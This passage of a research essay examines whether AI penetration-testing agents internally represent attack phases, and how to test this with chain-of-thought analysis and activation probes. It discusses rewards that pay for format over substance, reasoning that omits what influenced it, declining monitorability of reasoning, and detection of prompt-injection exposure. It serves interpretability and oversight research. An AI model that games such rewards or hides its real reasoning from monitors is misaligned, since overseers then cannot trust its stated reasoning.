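| The same command as the walkthrough | 1.0 (less for a partial match) |

In the online stage, the model issued commands in a capture-the-flag environment, where the task is to find a hidden string called the flag. It earned 1 point for the flag and 0.1 for each valid command that ran successfully. It lost 0.1 for a failed command and 0.2 for ending the episode with a wrong flag. The reward included nothing for headers or step numbers.

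In the offline stage, a reply with the correct header and step number but a useless command still earned 0.8 of the possible 1.8 points. The model can easily get the number right by counting the steps already in its prompt. The number also doesn't identify the attack phase. In the three-host attack, the correct header at step 4 is "Step 4" whether the agent is looking for an address or a password.

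The reward also did not depend on what the thinking block contained. A reply that called a scan "privilege escalation" would have received the same reward as one that called it "discovery", provided the commands matched. Training may still have favoured sensible thoughts indirectly. Kong and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization, which generates several replies to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a certain kind of thought tends to lead to the right command, the method reinforces the thought along with the command. But a thought can lead to the right command without accurately describing the agent's phase.

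So a correct step label is evidence that the model has learned the format. It would be evidence of awareness only if the label changed with the agent's situation when the format wasn't enough to predict it. For example, the model might name different tactics after two histories of the same length.

### Results without a test of the labels

Kong and colleagues tested the agent on the 33 tasks of AutoPenBench and the 40 of Cybench, and counted a task as solved if one of three attempts succeeded:

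| Training | AutoPenBench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 7.5% |
| Supervised imitation of walkthroughs | 3.0% | 7.5% |
| Offline stage only | 9.1% | 12.5% |
| Online stage only | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| Both stages | 24.2% | 15.0% |

Kong and colleagues conclude that the two stages work best together. This is plausible on AutoPenBench, where the full agent solved eight tasks and each partial version solved three. But on Cybench, the full agent solved only one more task than the offline version.

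Some versions were trained without the reward for the thinking block and the header, but each also differed from the full agent in other ways, so the experiment doesn't show whether that reward, or writing down the steps, helped. Kong and colleagues compared three other models with and without written reasoning, and the results were mixed. On AutoPenBench, reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 18.2% to 27.3% but lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 15.2% to 9.1%. These are differences of only two or three tasks, and both models date from 2025.

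A captured flag doesn't confirm that the agent went through the stages it wrote down, because an agent that writes "exploitation" and submits the right flag may still have found it by a shortcut. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined the records of 1,435 attempts by six models. Depending on the benchmark, only 62% to 87% of the captured flags came from an exploit verifiable from the record.

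### Whether reasoning mentions what influenced it

Researchers often test written reasoning by planting a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a suggested answer in the prompt. If the model switches to the suggested answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions that influence.

In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, described the hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a similar model without that training. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models and six kinds of hint, and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Young also reports that the rates depend on how acknowledgements are judged. Three methods of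 classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, so a low rate doesn't necessarily make the rest of the reasoning unfaithful. Suppose a note in a red agent's prompt suggests attacking host B. The agent writes that it has B's address and needs a password, then searches for one. It doesn't mention the note, but its account of the phase may still be accurate.

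Timing gives more direct evidence. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tried to predict the final answers of two large reasoning models from partial reasoning. It used three methods: training probes on the activations, forcing the model to answer early, and asking another language model to judge from the text alone whether the reasoning had reached an answer. On fairly easy questions that mostly need recall, the probes could predict the answer long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the probes and the text-based judge improved at more similar rates. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between the two rates was 0.417 on the easy questions and 0.012 on the hard ones.

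Written reasoning therefore seems to reflect a model's computation better when the model needs it to find the answer. If the same applies to a penetration-testing agent, the agent may rely on its written reasoning to work out how to combine three findings but not to run a routine scan.

### When the action follows the text

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) studied this in *Computation, Not Memory*, using a task with a changing state, which makes it closer to a network attack. An agent has to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. It sometimes receives a message that a file's lock has changed, but the message doesn't include whether the file is now locked. The agent has to work that out from the history in its prompt, much as a red agent has to work out what it still needs.

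Qwen3-8B violated a lock in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file when it acted without written reasoning. The rate fell to between 1.4% and 2.3% when it wrote reasoning before each action. Neither filler text of the same length nor an accurate table of the locks had this effect. Mouseli and Moayedi also replaced the agent's reasoning with reasoning written for a history in which one lock was different. The agent then acted on the replacement, even where the replacement contradicted the agent's own history.

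This is good evidence that the text can drive the action. But it concerns models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, and larger models may work out more of their answer before they write anything. Boppana and colleagues found that larger models' answers to easy questions were more predictable at the start of the reasoning. OpenAI also stated in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor.

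Old statements can mislead an agent. In 75 of Mouseli and Moayedi's test cases, a note correctly described a file as unlocked, but a later event locked it. When Qwen3-8B acted without new reasoning, it moved the locked file in 10 cases with its notes removed and in 31 with them kept. With new reasoning and the old notes, it still did so in 21. A red agent that wrote "still need a password for B" might likewise keep searching after it had found one. Its written stage would then explain its behaviour well but describe its actual situation inaccurately.

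### Errors in reading a stated stage

An agent's words can also seem to contradict its actions because the researcher misreads the words. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play poker and compared their stated decisions with their actions. When a program searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise", Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed to contradict itself in 26.4% of cases. When the model had to put its decision in an explicit tag, the figure was 0.7%. The free text often mentioned several options, and the program picked the wrong one.

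Stage names would cause the same trouble. A red agent might write, "I have the address, so I need a password before I can connect." A program that took the last recognisable phrase would label this as lateral movement, although the agent is in credential access. *PACT* (2026), which trains agents to operate phone apps in line with their written plans, reports similar errors in its automatic check, where a mention of an app's "Home" tab can count as a plan to press the phone's home button. Requiring a stage tag would avoid most of these errors, but rewarding the tag would bring back the problem with Pentest-R1's headers.

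Wang found more mismatches between the reasoning and the stated decision. In about a third of Haiku's errors that Wang could interpret, the model estimated its chances reasonably well and stated the right rule, but announced a decision that broke it. A red agent could similarly list its findings correctly but name the wrong stage, then act as if it were in that stage.

When one model plans and another acts, the actor can follow the planner's next step even though the two describe the current state differently. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that the two models disagreed about the current state in 26.5% of cases when both were Claude Opus 5, and in 41.6% when both were GPT-5.6 Sol. Replacing screenshots with text descriptions reduced these rates to 9.6% and 2.5%. Mismatches also occurred in 82.9% of the cases where the actor followed the planner's subgoals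 perfectly.

### Decoding stages from the activations

Researchers can also fit probes to a language model's activations, as they do with a Sokoban agent's. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) came close to decoding phases in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*. Their agent, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. The next subtask depends only on whether the agent holds the key and whether the door is open.

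Before the model began to reason, linear probes predicted both facts with 100% accuracy on states outside their training data. But the prompt includes the whole grid and whether the agent has the key, so the probes may have recovered little more than the input. After the reasoning, accuracy fell to about 89% for both facts. The activations just before an action may hold less information about the general situation and more about the next move.

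Okcu and colleagues tried to change the agent's next move by editing its text and its activations, but they didn't edit the patterns for the key or the door. Adding a sentence saying that the agent's second choice was correct switched its preference in every case where its confidence was below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where it was at least 95%. A neutral sentence switched the preference in 9.6% of cases. Adding an activation pattern associated with a different move produced that move 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random pattern did. Replacing all of one layer's activations over the last 12 reasoning tokens (words or parts of words) with those from another decision worked at most 20.8% of the time.

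As Okcu and colleagues point out, these failures don't show that the model ignores the information. A language model can look back at its prompt and earlier reasoning, so the original information probably remained available after the edit. This makes a failed intervention harder to interpret than in a small recurrent network, where the researcher can overwrite most of the memory.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the same difficulty with GPT-OSS-20B. Their edits changed the agent's choices only when applied to every layer at once. They also trained decoders to predict the agent's next ten moves, using the moves it later made as labels. The best decoder predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time from activations recorded after reasoning, and 41.5% from those recorded before. The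 best result for predicting the next five moves in order was 7.3%, from activations recorded before reasoning.

Arghal and colleagues compare these figures with random guessing among four directions, which would get all five moves right only 0.1% of the time. That baseline is too easy to beat, because a direct route to a goal below and to the right of the agent uses only two directions, and guessing between those would be right about 3% of the time. The activations probably contain some information about later moves, but much less than the Sokoban network's did.

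A probe can also predict an agent's progress without using information about its task. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a probe on a robot policy built from a language model predicted the robot's progress with an R² of 0.95. Its predictions barely changed when the researchers gave the robot a different instruction, so it was probably relying on the camera images alone. The researchers then retrained the probe on examples in which a changed instruction counted as no progress. The new probe responded to the instruction, but its R² on the original task fell to 0.33. A probe on a red agent might likewise track how many hosts the agent has captured, whatever the agent's goal.

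The closest result in security is *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), which uses a probe to detect whether a tool-using agent has read planted instructions, for example on a web page. When the probe detects them, the system inserts a piece of reasoning into the agent's text. The probe gives a useful warning that the agent itself has been exposed to an attack, but it doesn't identify an attack phase. Two searches of arXiv found no study that decodes the attack stage from a language-model penetration-testing agent.

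### What agreement between text and activations would show

Text is often available when the model's weights are not, and it can contain details that a researcher didn't think to label, such as which host the agent is targeting and why. A probe can detect only the labels it was trained on, but it can do so before the agent has written anything about them. In Okcu and colleagues' experiment, the agent's preferred move usually settled about halfway through the reasoning. When the text also contained a clear commitment, the preference had nearly always settled first, by a median of 523 tokens.

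Suppose an agent writes "credential access" at step 7 of the three-host attack, and a probe on its activations also predicts credential access. If the researcher recorded the activations after the agent wrote this, the probe may have detected only the words. If the probe's training labels came from the agent's own statements, it may have learned to predict what the agent writes. If the labels instead came from the action log and the activations from before the statement, the agreement would suggest that the statement reflects something the network had already computed.

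Even when the agent's text and activations agree, both could be wrong about the attack. If the agent has mistaken an ordinary string for a password, both may indicate lateral movement when it still needs a password. This would help someone predict the agent's next command but mislead them about how far the attack has got.

Agreement also doesn't show that the phase affects the command, since the agent would search in discovery as well as in credential access. Cases where the text and the probe disagree can be more informative. Suppose the text still names credential access, the probe indicates lateral movement, and the agent connects to the next host. The written stage is probably out of date, and the action fits the activations better. If the agent keeps searching instead, it may be following its old note, or the probe may be wrong. Replacing the note with an accurate one and rerunning the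 same step would help distinguish these explanations.

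## How to test whether a decoded phase is reliable

A probe that predicts a red agent's phase correctly 88% of the time may have found the phase in the network, or an easier way to get the same answers. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the main doubts about the method, most of them from researchers who looked for grammar inside language models. Belinkov gives the example of a score of 87.8, which could be high or low depending on the probe, its training examples and the labels, as well as the network. The score therefore means little until the researcher compares it with a baseline.

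### Easier ways to predict the phase

When the agent's input already determines the phase, a probe may only repeat the calculation that produced the labels. A baseline probe fitted to the input, as in the Sokoban experiments, reveals this. For a recurrent agent, the baseline's input should include a running summary of past findings.

A probe can also guess the phase from the step number, because most attacks begin with discovery and end with privilege escalation, and a recurrent network can easily count steps. The baseline should therefore also include the step number, the number of hosts captured, and the agent's last and next actions. It also helps to test the probe on one step number at a time. If half of all sixth steps are in discovery and half in privilege escalation, a probe that relies on the count will get only half of them right.

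A stricter check keeps each episode's activations but replaces its phase labels with those from the same steps of another episode. The researcher then trains and tests the probe again. The new labels still follow the step number in the usual way, but they no longer describe the agent's own situation, so any success must come from timing. In the three-host network, where every episode has the same nine moves, the probe does equally well on both sets of labels.

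Belinkov also recommends comparing the probe's accuracy with an upper limit, such as the score of a dedicated model that predicts the label without using the network's activations. Here that would be a large classifier with access to the agent's whole history. If it reaches only 90%, a probe at 88% is already close to the limit. The limit for the activations may be lower, because a network can merge phases that call for the same actions.

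### Rare phases

Accuracy can hide a complete failure on a rare phase. In an invented set of attacks, 55% of steps are in discovery, 25% in credential access, 15% in lateral movement and 5% in privilege escalation:

| Decoder | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "discovery" | 55% | 0.18 |
| Perfect, except that it labels privilege escalation as lateral movement | 95% | 0.71 |

The decoder that always answers "discovery" has an F1 of 0.71 for that phase (a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 1) and 0 for the other three, so its macro F1, the average over the four phases, is 0.18. The other decoder has an F1 of 1 for discovery and credential access. Only 15 of every 20 steps it labels as lateral movement are correct, which gives an F1 of 0.86 for that phase. Its F1 for privilege escalation is 0, and its macro F1 is 0.71. This decoder is right 95% of the time but never recognises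 privilege escalation, when the attacker is about to take full control of a machine. A researcher can tell from the macro F1 that something is wrong, but needs a table of which phases the probe confuses to identify the problem.

Suppose that a probe on the activations scores 88% in these attacks, and a baseline probe given only the observation and step number scores 86%. The first probe makes only one-seventh fewer errors than the baseline, and even that difference could be due to chance. With 100 test episodes of 20 steps, the standard error of the 88% is 0.7 percentage points if all 2,000 steps are independent, but 3.2 points if the probe gets each episode either entirely right or entirely wrong. In practice, the standard error falls between these values. The comparison is fairer if both probes are scored on the same episodes and the uncertainty is estimated by resampling whole episodes.

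A two-point gain could still matter if it came entirely from privilege escalation, because it would amount to 40% of the steps in that phase. The researcher should therefore compare the probe with the baseline separately for each phase.

### Keeping training and test data apart

A hidden state usually changes little from one step to the next, and the phase often stays the same. If the researcher splits the steps at random, step 10 of an attack may be in the training data and step 11 in the test data, and a probe can score well by recognising the episode. Keeping all the steps of an episode in the same part of the data avoids this. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) split its data this way for probes on a robot policy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) kept together all the hidden states from one chain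 of a language model's reasoning.

A probe should be tested on computer network layouts it has never seen, not just on new episodes from the same networks. Simon and colleagues trained their best type of agent on four fixed networks, where it averaged a reward of 195, but it failed badly on 100 new ones. The same type of agent, trained on a new network in every episode, averaged 167 on both familiar and unfamiliar networks. They explain that an agent trained on only four networks can memorise which actions follow which observations. A probe on such an agent could pass a test on new episodes from those four networks without detecting anything that could properly be called a phase.

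Even randomly generated network layouts have regularities. Simon and colleagues found that all but one of their methods earned the most reward on networks of seven hosts, which they attribute to the generator putting the seventh host in a predictable place. A probe might learn that an agent acting on host 7 has nearly finished. Training the agent with its hosts listed in a random order would remove that clue.

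### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's success could come from the probe itself. Their probes predicted the part of speech of each word in a sentence from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always count as a preposition. Since these labels follow no rule of grammar, the probe has to memorise them word by word. The selectivity of a probe is

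selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe scored a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task but was far better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the probe's hidden layer helped a lot, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not solve the problem.

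For a red agent, the equivalent control would give each distinct observation a random phase. This works only if there are many distinct observations. An agent in the three-host network sees five kinds of result (an address, a password, a connection, a refusal or new rights), and even a linear probe can learn an arbitrary label for each. Its selectivity would be close to zero even though it is about as simple as a probe can be. Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words better than properties of whole sentences. An attack phase is more like a property of a whole sentence because it depends on what came before, so swapping labels between episodes is probably the better control.

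*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a different objection to judging a probe by its accuracy on a control task. Its probe reached 74.48% on such a task, which would suggest that the probe was unselective, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. When activations identify each word clearly, even a weak probe can learn random labels for the words, so control accuracy can be high. The paper argues that a probe able to learn the control task by itself should do so with any activations. If a probe learns the task from a trained agent's activations but not from random ones, its success is partly due to the agent's network.

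### Networks that never learned the phase

Accuracy alone can also fail to show what training changed in a network. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe was right 96.6% of the time on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% of the time on a network of similar design whose recurrent layers had never been trained. The selectivities differed more, at 31.4 and 20.6, which Hewitt and Liang take as a sign that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

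*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test. The researcher applies the same method to many copies of the network with random weights, and counts a finding only if the trained network's result clearly differs from theirs. In the paper's analyses of probing, the test eliminated some false findings and considerably reduced others.

Comparing the trained agent with a random-weight network is especially important when the agent is recurrent, because a recurrent network carries traces of earlier inputs from step to step even with random weights. A probe might decode the phase from those traces. To make the comparison fair, the researcher should feed the random network the same observations that the trained agent received. If the random network chose its own actions, it would seldom reach the later phases, and the probe would have few examples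 of them.

If a probe predicts the phase better from the trained agent than from a random network, training made the phase easier to read, but the phase was not necessarily useful to the agent. Belinkov describes an experiment in which he, Ravichander and Hovy trained language models on data where one property never varied, so knowing it could not help. Probes could still learn to predict it from the models' activations. To run a similar test for privilege escalation, a researcher could train a second red agent on computer networks where every successful connection brings administrator rights, then feed it recordings from ordinary attacks. If a probe for privilege escalation worked as well on this agent as on the original, the pattern in the original might be a by-product of processing the input.

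### New layouts, opponents and training runs

A language model probe's score can fall considerably when the data changes. *Latent Undertow* (2026) trained probes on 28 datasets at a time and tested them on a 29th. The AUC, which is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, was 0.998 on familiar kinds of data. On the unfamiliar datasets that contained both positive and negative examples, the best probe design averaged 0.918, so the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.2% to 8.2%. The standard deviation of accuracy was 25 to 30 percentage points across the datasets left out, compared with about one point in ordinary cross-validation, and the choice of dataset mattered more than the design of the probe. A phase probe that passes a test on one new layout may therefore fail on another.

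Mehrafarin and Konstas found that probes transferred partially between tasks. They copied hidden states from a language model's written reasoning into a run where the model had to answer directly, and trained probes to predict which states would produce the right answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUC was 0.84 on new questions from the same task, 0.71 on other tasks of the same type and 0.65 on tasks of a different type. They report that a probe beat chance in 587 of 600 pairs of tasks. But at an AUC of 0.65, a probe ranks a state that fails above one that succeeds about a third of the time, so beating chance is not enough to show that a phase probe is reliable.

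A probe can fail on new data even when the information is still present. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studied probes that estimate whether a model's answer is correct. A probe trained on one dataset could fail on another where a newly trained probe did well, because the relation between activations and correctness had changed. So if a phase probe fails on new layouts, the researcher should train a new probe on those layouts. If it succeeds, the phase is still decodable, but the network doesn't represent it with the same pattern in every layout.

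Some methods may help find a pattern that carries over to new data. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) found small sets of 8 to 15 directions in a model's activations on which an old probe did nearly as well as one trained on the new data. However, the search needed labelled examples from the new data, and simpler ways of ranking the directions failed to find these sets. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) describes an easier method, which rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. This made probes less dependent on misleading cues, even when the researcher didn't know what the cues were. Whitening might help when the step number accounts for most of the variation in the agent's hidden state.

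Changing the opponent is a useful test because it can separate the phase from the step number. If a simulated defender wipes a captured host at step 15, the attack falls back to an earlier phase while the step count keeps rising. A probe that tracks the phase should also return to the earlier phase, but only after the agent has received some sign of the loss. If the probe returns to it before that, the labels or the observations have probably leaked information that the agent didn't have.

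To test whether a result holds across training seeds, the researcher repeats the whole experiment for each agent and compares the results. One agent's probe can't be expected to work on another, because agents trained from different random weights may store the same information in different units. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, include stability across seeds and data splits in their standards for probing, and recommend reporting every layer's score, not only the best one.

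### Which labels to trust

All these tests assume that the labels are correct, but the correct label for an attack phase is often unclear. One action can serve several ATT&CK tactics, and an agent can be scanning one host while another is ready to be exploited. A single softmax probe has to split a total probability of 100% between the phases, whereas a separate yes-or-no probe for each tactic allows two to be active at once. Labelling each host separately avoids having to assign one phase to the whole computer network.

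More data can't always settle which phase an agent is in. Simon and colleagues' transformer agent, for example, appears never to scan and instead tries one exploit after another until something works. It is in discovery if the phase depends on what it has found, because it doesn't know what the host runs, but in lateral movement if the phase depends on the purpose of its actions. A probe trained on one set of labels would seem to fail when tested on the other, even though the agent is the same.

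Boundaries cause smaller disagreements that add up. Does lateral movement begin when the agent finds a password, or when it tries to connect? In an attack of 20 steps with six changes of phase, two labellers whose boundaries always differ by one step will disagree on 30% of the steps. Before training a probe, at least two people should label the same episodes independently, and the researcher should correct their agreement for chance:

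κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two people labelling at random in the invented phase proportions above would agree on 39% of steps. If two real labellers agree on 90%, κ is (0.90 − 0.39)/0.61 ≈ 0.84. A program that computes the labels would always agree with itself, but this would show only that its rule is consistent. Scoring the probe separately on the steps where people agree is useful, because its mismatches with the labels on other steps may be reasonable.

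The agent may divide an attack into phases that match no human scheme. Belinkov points out that probing requires choosing the property in advance, and mentions work by Michael, Botha and Tenney that instead found clusters in the activations. Some clusters matched known categories, such as whether a word refers to a person, while others matched nothing that linguists usually label. A researcher could group a red agent's hidden states by similarity and then read the action logs to see what the members of each group have in common. One group might contain the states in which the agent has found something but not used it yet. That group would span several tactics, but it could reflect what the agent needs to remember.

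Clusters tend to follow whatever varies most in the activations, which may be the host or the step number, and an important phase that changes the activations only slightly could be absorbed into a larger cluster. Naming the clusters afterwards also gives the researcher a lot of freedom to choose names that fit. With fifty clusters, a few will probably look like privilege escalation by chance, and if each step has its own cluster, every cluster will fit its name perfectly.

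Fixed labels seem better for monitoring, because an operator needs the same categories for every agent, while clusters are better for finding out what a particular network distinguishes. To test the cluster names, the researcher should choose the groups and their names using one set of layouts, write down a rule for each name, and check the rules on layouts she hasn't looked at. She should also cluster the activations of an untrained network. If those groups are just as easy to name, the names aren't evidence of anything the agent learned.

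### A test protocol for a recurrent red agent

Simon and colleagues' modified simulator, StochNASim, would be a good place to run such a test, since its networks change every episode and its agents need to remember their findings. But its standard settings have only two operating systems and two services, so there are four exploits and an agent loses little by guessing. Three operating systems and five services would make 15 exploits, which would give an agent a good reason to scan first and remember what it found. If only one exploit works, an agent that guesses would need eight attempts on average and lose 24 points, while an agent that scans twice and then uses the right exploit would lose 5.

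The researcher trains five recurrent agents from different random weights. Each should first pass a competence test, because Simon and colleagues' recurrent agents needed almost twice as many steps as their better agents and had trouble reaching distant parts of the largest networks. Each agent should also choose different actions after the same latest result when its earlier findings differ. If it doesn't, there is little point in searching its memory for a phase.

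StochNASim has no passwords, which leaves three phases. The label depends on the agent's knowledge of the host it acts on next and its access to that host. The phase is discovery if the agent lacks information it needs, lateral movement if it knows enough to choose an exploit but has no access, and privilege escalation if it has ordinary access and knows enough to raise it. A program computes these labels from the full action log. A second set of labels is based on the purpose of each action. The researcher fixes both sets before looking at any activations.

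She then records each agent on 3,000 layouts of five to seven hosts. She trains the probe on 2,000 of them, uses 500 to choose the layer and settings, and sets aside the other 500 for the final test. Networks of eight hosts, which have an additional subnet, are a harder test. She scores a linear baseline on the same data, combining the running summary with the step number, the number of captured hosts and the last and next actions. She also repeats the probing with swapped labels and with untrained networks, and trains a large classifier on the full history to estimate the upper limit.

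For the interventions, she needs a pattern that separates two phases. The difference between their average hidden states may work better than the probe's weights, because, as Mehrafarin and Konstas note, the weights also cancel noise and needn't point from one class to the other. In their experiments, however, patterns built separately for each question raised Llama's accuracy from 46% to 85%, while a pattern averaged over each task left it at 46%. Part of the gain came from using the correct answers to choose the states. Still, an average phase pattern could fail where one made for a single layout works, so both are worth trying. An LSTM, the recurrent design that Simon and colleagues used, carries two lists of numbers from step to step, and the intervention should change both.

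Each edit comes with a prediction:

- When the agent is about to scan an unfamiliar host, a change from discovery to lateral movement should make it try an exploit instead. Its choice of exploit should be no better than a guess. If it picks the right one, the edit has probably carried over a finding about the host along with the phase.
- When the agent has finished scanning and is about to use an exploit, a change back to discovery should make it repeat a scan. The edit should also delay the exploit for longer than one step if the changed phase persists in memory.
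- Removing the phase pattern should cause mistakes where the agent has to remember its findings, and few where the latest result is enough.

Barez and colleagues describe the removal method, amnesic probing. It subtracts from the hidden state h the part that lies along the probe's direction w:

new h = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w.

For example, if h = (2, 1) and w = (1, 1), the new h is (0.5, −0.5), and the probe's weighted sum is zero. With several phases, the researcher repeats this for each direction until a new linear probe can no longer find the phase. The effect she measures can also depend on the test inputs. Belinkov cites an experiment in which Giulianelli and others edited a language model's record of singular and plural. The edit had little effect on ordinary text but improved the model's performance on sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement. The researcher also needs to compare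 every edit with random changes of the same size, as Bush and colleagues did in their Sokoban experiments.

The researcher should decide what would count as failure before she opens the final test data. The thresholds here are a matter of judgement:

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Macro F1 is less than 0.05 above the best baseline on new layouts | No good evidence that the network computes the phase |
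| Untrained networks or swapped labels do about as well | The score comes from stored inputs or timing |
| F1 for any one phase is below 0.5 | The probe is unfit to detect that phase, whatever its average |
| The probe fails on eight-host networks, but a fresh one succeeds | The phase is decodable, but its pattern depends on the layout |
| Fewer than four of the five agents pass | The finding concerns particular training runs |
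| Edits do no more than random changes | No evidence that the agent uses the decoded pattern |
| Edits change the next action but nothing afterwards | The pattern may represent the action and not the phase |

A failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the network may hold a second copy of the phase that the edit missed. Even if the edit fails, the probe might still be useful as a monitor. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that probing should only suggest hypotheses about causes, but accepts that a correlation can sometimes be enough if it holds on the data where people will use the probe.

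The protocol needs to be tested on agents already known to store the phase or not to store it. The researcher could train one recurrent agent with an extra reward for reporting its phase correctly, which forces it to keep the phase in memory, and make its choice of action depend on that report. A second agent could be built by hand to succeed with a single bit of memory, as in the three-host attack. If the protocol misses the phase in the reporting agent, or finds four phases in the one-bit agent, there is little reason to trust its result on an ordinary red agent.
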